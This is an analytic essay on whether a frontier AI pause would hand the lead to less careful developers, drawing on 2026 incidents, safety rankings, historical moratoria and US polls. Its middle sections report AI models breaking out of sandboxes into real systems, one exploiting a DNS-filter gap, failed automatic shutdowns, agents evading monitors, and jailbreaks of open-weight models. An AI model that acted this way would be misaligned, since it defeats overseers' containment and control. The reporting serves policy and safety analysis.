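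By Mozilla's figures, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, and the task length open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If closed models stopped improving and that pace continued, open-weight models would catch up in about three months. The AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year starts from a similar lead but allows for copying to fade as the gap closes.

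Some evidence supports the slower estimate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so badly at hacking. American developers try to block dangerous requests, so a rival that relies on their models' output would find hacking harder to copy than web design. But Moonshot improved quickly even at hacking. Its next model came out about three months later and matched Anthropic's June model in AISI's tests, though those tests differed from the earlier ones, so they don't give an exact rate of improvement.

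American restrictions could also make Chinese developers take longer to catch up. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months.

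Whether premise 2 is true therefore depends mainly on how long the pause lasts. Chinese developers probably couldn't overtake the United States during a pause of two or three months. A six-month pause, the length proposed in 2023, would be risky if they kept their current speed, but fairly safe if the AI Futures Project is right about copying. A unilateral pause of much more than a year would very likely give them the lead unless the United States also did a lot to slow them down.

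### Differences in safety practice

Whether that would be dangerous depends on premise 3, that the followers are less careful. The broadest comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), grades nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Safety frameworks are companies' published rules for what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The institute favors a moratorium on superintelligence, so it may grade more harshly than others would, but this shouldn't affect the companies' ranking much.

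Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ and a score of 2.66, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta came fourth, followed by the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which ranked ahead of the American company xAI. Three companies failed: xAI with 0.65, China's DeepSeek with 0.47, and France's Mistral, which came last.

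The leading companies are therefore more careful on average, as premise 3 requires, but nationality is a poor guide to how careful the others are. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was "a global problem, not a regional one". Companies that are careful now may also become less so. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed this between 2024 and 2026, which the institute's reviewers criticized.

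The index leaves out Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model, and its grades don't certify how safe any particular model is. Z.ai, for example, did better than xAI in July. In August it released GLM-5.3, which *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes as having no meaningful safeguards against misuse. In the paper's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, and never worked against Claude models with safeguards switched on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and they chose the tests.

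Government testers, who have no such commercial interest, found much the same problem with Moonshot's models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with simulated attacks without objecting. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) says that Moonshot deliberately limited its next model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

Limiting what a model can do suits an open-weight release better than teaching the model to refuse, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. But considerable ability remains. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated company networks and didn't refuse any of the tasks.

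Chinese officials have started to express more concern about loss of control. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. These statements are evidence that Chinese leaders care about the danger, but much weaker evidence that Chinese companies will soon have to be careful, because the essay isn't binding and the agency only announced plans.

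### When the careful developers' models broke out

The leaders' record in 2026 was also worse than their grades suggest. After the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anthropic described four of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and in September, The Indian Express reported one at Google.

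These are the four highest-ranked companies in the index. Even the most careful developers probably can't yet contain their models reliably. Companies that test for dangerous abilities and publish what goes wrong will probably also have more incidents on record than companies that do neither. A developer with no reported incidents may be safer, may have weaker models, or may not have looked for any.

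So a count of incidents can't show who is most careful. But the incidents do suggest that the leaders are less safe than supporters of racing ahead often assume, in which case losing the lead would do less harm. In the first example with invented numbers, a pause was worth it if the chance of losing the lead was below about 29 percent. If the careful developer's risk without a pause is 16 percent instead of 10, and a pause removes the same share of it, that limit rises to about 62 percent.

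The evidence for premise 3 is also about different dangers. Tests of Chinese models show fairly clearly that their safeguards against misuse are weaker. These tests mostly measure whether a model will help an attacker, which is little evidence of whether its developer could keep control of a much more capable one. The American companies have published worrying evidence about their own ability to keep control, and there is much less evidence about their Chinese rivals.

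### Three kinds of less careful developer

People who warn that a pause would help "bad actors" may mean a rival company, a rival state or a small group with a downloaded model. A pause would affect each differently.

Small groups can already do harm with models that other people trained. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could break into recent versions of Firefox using about $1,000 of compute, working from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in AISI's simulated networks cost about $42 each.

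But these groups can't train a frontier model, so they can't take the lead during a pause. What they can do depends on what companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish. A pause in the United States would affect them indirectly. Open-weight developers would have less to copy, so their models might improve more slowly. But defenders now get a few months with stronger closed models before attackers can download something similar, and they would lose that advantage if closed models stood still while open-weight ones caught up. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Companies that publish weights, and those that deliver security fixes slowly, affect the danger from these groups much more than a frontier pause would.

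Rival companies matter most when one company stops alone. If Anthropic paused, OpenAI and Google would be close behind, and so might xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which got a failing grade. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center in the world, so the least careful of the big American developers isn't short of compute. Some of these companies could pass Anthropic within weeks or months. This is a strong reason to want a law that binds every American developer, which would remove the problem without any agreement with China.

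A pause across the whole United States wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so the main concern in that case is a rival state. China has companies that can train models close to the frontier, and the American government can only slow them down from outside. Their shortage of chips and dependence on American models give the United States some time, probably at least a few months. If Moonshot overtook the paused American companies and kept publishing its weights, small groups would gain too, because anyone could then download the most capable model in the world.

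## What happened when researchers and companies held back

Past cases of restraint are better evidence than measurements of chips and models, which can't show whether a rival would carry on during a pause or whether those who stopped would use the time well. Two of the best-known cases come from biology in the 1970s, and they turned out very differently.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put off the experiment.

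In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Other work could continue. The request had no legal force, but Berg later wrote that everyone had observed it. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in 1976.

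Almost any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have broken the moratorium, and nobody inspected the laboratories. But academic scientists had little to gain from breaking it in secret, because the reward for an experiment comes from publishing it. A published violation would have been obvious to every colleague, journal and funder.

The moratorium delayed most of the affected researchers by about seven months. In that time they worked out levels of laboratory containment and planned strains of E. coli that could barely survive outside a laboratory. This is only weak evidence against premise 5, that the safety gained in a pause doesn't make up for the lost time. The experiments proved much safer than many people had feared, so the precautions may not have prevented much harm.

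Researchers found it harder to hold back once they were racing for a valuable result. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing with a Harvard group to clone the rat insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material. AI companies are more like the insulin team than like Berg's colleagues in 1974, and they can also profit from methods they never publish.

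### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and signed it immediately, but within about two years it began a large secret expansion of its program, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization for medical research. The Soviet program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

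The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but equipment for growing anthrax looks much like equipment for making vaccines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. The best evidence came from people inside the program, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

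This case strongly supports premise 1, that a pause binds only careful developers. But American restraint did less harm than one would expect from premise 4, that arriving first decides the outcome. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the only confirmed deaths from the Soviet program were among Soviet citizens. A hidden lead in AI would be more dangerous if AI gave its owner a decisive advantage.

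Nixon's restraint also failed to reassure the Soviets. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in a memoir that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991. This casts doubt on the AI Futures Project's hope that an American pause would show China that the United States is serious. Chinese leaders would probably need to see for themselves that work had stopped.

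The Soviet program also shows how limited Berg's success was. Its scientists later used genetic engineering to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, the kind of work Berg's letter had asked researchers to defer. The letter persuaded scientists who depended on each other's approval, but it didn't stop a secret military program.

An AI program would be harder to hide than a biological weapons program in some ways, because large data centers need a lot of power and cooling. But satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a new model or serving customers, just as they couldn't show whether a plant was making anthrax or vaccines.

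### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first slowed down after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The company immediately stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. On August 7, it concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

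The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to its newly secured systems first. It still released GPT-6 Astra within a month of the announcement. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, heavy use of the model had led OpenAI to stop taking new subscribers to its $200 plan.

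The second pause followed another escape, on September 20. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to ask an outside chatbot about a research question. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. According to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept working.

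OpenAI resumed training on October 1, this time without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. It abandoned the run that had escaped and planned a new one with more alignment work. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

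The September escape was a rough test of what OpenAI had achieved in August. That month, the company had described monitors that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a critical alert. On September 20, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, TechSpot reported, and staff took about two and a half more hours to end the run by hand.

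So by September OpenAI could notice an escape quickly but couldn't reliably prevent or stop one. This is evidence against premise 5 if the August work improved the monitoring, as seems likely, though two weeks was clearly too short to finish the work. METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reported that they had not verified this.

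Some of the slowdown will outlast both pauses. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. A company that keeps using this extra compute will be a little slower every month, which may eventually matter more than a two-week pause.

### Anthropic's pause and its delay

Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

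About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had already paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents came to light in July. It had also paused outside hacking tests of those models. Most of the training had resumed by September 1, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job.

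On November 30, this time without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. The company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

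Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from building and running frontier models to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the time it announced the delay. The delay covers pretraining but not the rest of the company's research and development, according to *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026). Customers could still use Anthropic's existing models.

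As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, to keep AI systems from building their own successors without people understanding or directing the work.

Earlier in 2026, according to Firstpost, Anthropic had revised its safety policy to weaken a promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. It slowed down within the same year anyway. This gives some support to Irving's doubts about promises to pause later, since Anthropic's own incidents were a better guide for outsiders to what it would do than its public promises were.

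### Why delaying one training run gains so little time

Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the six-week delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give a delay of less than a week.

The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Developers can keep improving their training methods and testing them on smaller models, then use what they have learned when the large training run starts. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 13 percent more out of the same chips. The model arrives later but is better than it would have been.

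The company loses the new model's help with research during those six weeks. If the model would, hypothetically, make research 6 percent faster, the company would lose about two and a half days of progress. The loss would be much larger if the model could do most of the research by itself. Delaying a single run therefore gains more time later, when AI does more of the research.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping to build its successor later, so the successor also arrives later, and the delays add up. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about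 two months and that of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The white-collar delay is probably longer because models improve faster once AI does the research, so a researcher working with a two-month-old model is further behind.

All these figures are medians from very wide ranges. The figure for the longer wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could get around it with a series of small updates, none of which counted as significant.

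A two-month wait would still be shorter than most estimates of the American lead over China. But a rule like this raised the overall risk in Gan's simulation, where a rival kept racing and the danger ended once the first country finished. The AI Futures Project wants a longer wait, which would allow more time for safety work but make that problem worse unless China slowed down too.

Days of delay are also a poor measure of what Anthropic might gain. If 100 people move to safety work for six weeks, they do more than eleven person-years of work, while Anthropic loses a few days of its lead. Provided they are useful in their new jobs, this trade looks much better than a plain delay. Premise 5 is weakest here, because a developer can sometimes improve safety considerably while giving up very little time.

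### Whether rivals gained ground

None of these pauses lasted long enough for China to take the lead. The longest was about six weeks, while the shortest estimate of the American lead over Chinese models was about three months. That lead also changes by weeks whenever anyone releases a strong model, so a two-week pause would hardly be noticeable.

The American companies were a harder test of the fear of falling behind because they are so closely matched. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best scores in the AI Safety Index, so it fits premise 1 that they were the ones to hold back. But both had slowed down at around the same time by early September, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Neither seems to have copied the other, since Anthropic began after its own incidents and said publicly that it didn't need to pause. Both had discovered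 that summer that their models could break into outside systems. So nothing in 2026 has yet shown what happens to a careful company that stops for months while an equally strong rival works at full speed.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's proposals, OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt it competitively, and argues that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Both claims are plausible, but the demand for Astra in September suggests that the August pause did little commercial damage. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, after it disclosed its summer pause and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. This is evidence against wolajacy's fear that a pause would drive investors away, at least if the pause is short. It is weaker evidence about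 longer delays, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after its shares began trading.

Holding back may help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it hadn't paused. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. If the best researchers prefer cautious employers, a reckless company that wants to pull ahead during a rival's pause also has to persuade them to work for it.

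Coordinating restraint was harder than holding back separately. In September, Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies. Such agreements among competitors can also raise legal problems, and TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Anthropic specified that it wanted a "lawful" way to coordinate.

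A government could remove that obstacle, but Trump didn't want to slow the companies down. After OpenAI's September pause, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead, according to Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). He had, however, agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

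Anthropic's November delay is too recent for anyone to know whether rivals will gain from it. At about the same time, OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits, which would require labs to show that their safeguards work before they pass certain levels of capability. The proposal didn't set the first of those levels. It could eventually slow every company that agreed to it, but it didn't commit OpenAI to a delay like Anthropic's.

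### Whether good practice spreads

Anthropic's strategy depends on rivals copying its good habits as well as its products. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. It works partly through hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

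This challenges premise 1. If good practice spreads through competition for staff and customers, a careful company can change how less careful ones behave without an agreement or a law. Amodei's account of hiring is first-hand, but he has an obvious interest in believing it, and he doesn't name the practices that spread.

Embedded evaluators are a better test. They are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, so that they can judge whether a company's safeguards work as it says. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access as the first step of Amodei's September plan and had begun working with them by November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

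Earlier in the year, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access for a trial review, and it brought in outside groups after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic then announced that it would work with METR too. So although the practice seems to have spread from one company to government policy in about two months, Anthropic, which is supposed to set the example, was partly following OpenAI. Both companies also had the same reason to invite outsiders in, because each had suffered embarrassing incidents and needed people to believe its explanations.

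A short review is also much easier to accept than a permanent evaluator who might find something inconvenient. The strongest evidence for Amodei's theory would be a company with a poor safety record, such as xAI, letting in permanent evaluators without pressure from a law or a scandal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

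Bad practice can spread as well. The leading companies have retreated from their bans on military uses, for example, which is hard to explain as a race to the top. Mowshowitz adds that when Anthropic leads in order to set a good example, it also pushes its rivals to build more capable models. He doesn't think the example is worth this, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Amodei himself writes that a company that isn't in the lead can still encourage a race to the top, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could slow down more than it has and keep some of its influence over how careful its rivals are.

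## Polls of public concern

In the United States, most adults are worried about AI and think it is developing too fast, and more than a quarter of voters say it is likely to cause human extinction. Almost every direct measure of concern contradicts the starting premise of the argument from public opinion, that few people worry much about AI. But very few voters put AI near the top when they choose among political issues, so someone who looked only at those rankings could easily conclude that nobody cares.

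The polls described here come from universities, news organizations and research firms that don't campaign on AI. Groups that do campaign also pay for polls, but their choice of questions makes the results harder to interpret.

### How worried Americans are

The Pew Research Center has asked much the same question since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. In a survey of 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally (Pew Research Center, 2026).

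The 52 percent leaves out many worried people, because those who feel equally concerned and excited are still concerned. Quinnipiac asks about the two feelings separately. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a phone survey of 1,397 adults that March, 38 percent were very concerned about AI and 42 percent somewhat concerned, or 80 percent in all. In the same poll, 35 percent were at least somewhat excited, so some people must have been both concerned and excited.

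*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that each asked for an overall view of AI. In all five, more people answered negatively than positively. The table shows four of the surveys, including Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey in 2026 | Adults | What it asked | Negative | In between | Positive |
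|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in people's daily lives | 55% | Not offered | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July | 1,320 | Effect on the United States over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |

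Much of the variation between polls probably comes from whether they offered a middle answer. Gallup offered one, and more than half of its respondents chose it, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick a side or give no opinion. Strong feelings are mostly negative. In the fifth survey, which Ipsos ran in October for ABC News and The Washington Post, 17 percent called AI an extremely bad thing for society and 2 percent an extremely good one.

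Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18, after a summer in which AI models broke into real companies' systems. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people than before worried that AI was moving too fast. The share who expected AI to harm the environment and schools also rose sharply, mainly because of young adults.

In a July poll by the research firm HarrisX, however, 56 percent of 2,011 registered voters had a favorable view of AI and 36 percent had an unfavorable one (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). A few months earlier, an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters had found more negative views than favorable ones, at 46 percent to 26 percent (The Washington Times, 2026).

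Opinion probably didn't swing that far in AI's favor, since other pollsters found it steady or getting worse. In NBC's poll, 28 percent of voters took neither side, compared with 8 percent in HarrisX's. But even among those who took a side, 64 percent were negative in NBC's poll and only 39 percent in HarrisX's. The two pollsters may have reached different kinds of people.

### Random samples and volunteers

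Pollsters find people in two main ways. For a probability sample, they pick addresses or phone numbers at random and try to persuade whoever they reach to take part. Quinnipiac dials random numbers. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos use standing panels whose members joined after a random invitation, usually by mail. Anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel, often in return for small payments. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and HarrisX usually does too.

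With either kind of sample, pollsters give some answers more weight so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting can't fully correct an opt-in sample, because people who volunteer for online surveys may differ from other people in ways the pollster doesn't measure, such as how comfortable they are with technology. Some also click through the questions without reading them. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its probability panel the same question, 3 percent agreed.

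Opt-in samples don't always make people look happier with AI, though. In a May YouGov poll, which also used an opt-in sample, 51 percent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 25 percent were optimistic. HarrisX's sampling therefore can't fully explain its result. Still, many other polls contradict that result, and most of them used better samples.

### Whether AI is developing too fast

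In February 2026, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Another 19 percent thought the pace was about right, 2 percent thought it was too slow and 16 percent weren't sure. In October, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

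YouGov's figure in May was higher, at 71 percent, but its three answers (too fast, about right and too slow) add up to 100 percent, so nobody is counted as unsure. Excluding unsure respondents would raise Pew's figure to 75 percent. YouGov's volunteers and Pew's randomly selected respondents therefore gave much the same answer to this question.

More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four opinions about what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent wanted the companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. Although fewer people wanted to stop, more than three quarters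 of Quinnipiac's sample wanted one or the other. An even larger share, 86 percent, wanted to make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

Asking people whether AI is moving too fast doesn't show whether they would still want American companies to slow down if Chinese ones didn't. Annenberg came closer to that subject in February and March, when it asked 1,330 adults how AI would affect American competition with China over the next 10 years. About 43 percent expected a negative effect, 5 percent expected a positive one, and 30 percent weren't sure, the highest unsure share for any of the 13 subjects Annenberg asked about. The answers are hard to interpret because a negative effect could mean that China pulls ahead or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. Still, few Americans seem to expect AI to help their country against China, as opponents of a pause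 often promise it will.

### How many people expect extinction

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

Other pollsters get much higher numbers by asking about worry or risk. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another September poll, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk.

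These results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might reasonably tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The 27 percent better indicates how many people expect a catastrophe, while Quinnipiac's 73 percent better indicates how many take the possibility seriously.

People worry more about misuse than about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents harming humanity on their own.

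### The harms people expect first

Annenberg asked about 13 subjects, most of them closer to everyday life than extinction, which it did not include. People were most negative about privacy and data security, where 69 percent expected AI to have a negative effect and 6 percent a positive one. Children's safety online came next (61 percent negative), followed by jobs (58 percent) and the accuracy of online news (51 percent). Medical research was the only subject on which more people were positive than negative, by 57 percent to 16. Annenberg asked about some subjects in the spring and others in the summer, so small differences in ranking mean little.

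Fox News asked voters about a shorter list in April. They rated AI's effects on privacy and jobs worst, with 63 percent saying it hurt privacy and 56 percent saying it hurt job creation in the United States (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In both polls, the pollster wrote the list, and people who had to name a harm themselves might answer differently.

More people now expect AI to cause job losses. Pew found that 71 percent of adults thought AI would lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Gallup found that 79 percent expected fewer jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73 percent in 2025.

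Far fewer people are concerned about losing their own jobs. In March, 30 percent of employed adults told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier, while 69 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When YouGov asked about jobs that people "and their families" depend on, 51 percent were somewhat or very worried. This share may be higher because people who feel secure at work can still worry about their relatives' jobs.

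### How concern has changed since 2023

Most of the rise in Pew's figure took place in less than a year. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
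| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before Pew's December 2022 survey, and the Future of Life Institute published its open letter four months before Pew's 2023 survey. Pew's numbers can't show whether either event changed people's minds. The figure for all adults has moved by no more than two points since 2023, which could easily be chance because the margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points.

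The total held steady, but two age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were mainly concerned rose 13 points, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell 12 points. Figures for a single age group are less reliable, but the older group's share fell every year, so its decline is unlikely to be due to chance. Young adults were by far the least worried age group in 2023 and are now about as worried as people over 65.

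Gallup found the same change among the young. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026. Among all adults, the share fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent, whereas Pew found almost no change. Young people seem to be particularly worried about work. In YouGov's May poll, they were the age group most likely to think the pace of AI was about right, but 60 percent were at least somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on.

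When Quinnipiac asked about daily life in April 2025, 44 percent expected AI to do them more harm than good. This rose to 55 percent in March 2026 and was 53 percent in September. Between the last two polls, several companies admitted that their models had attacked outside systems, but this apparently did little to change what people expected AI to do to their own lives. People may have worried more about larger dangers. YouGov also polled in September, and one of its reports is titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026).

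### Democrats and Republicans

In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties were level by 2025, and in June 2026, 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

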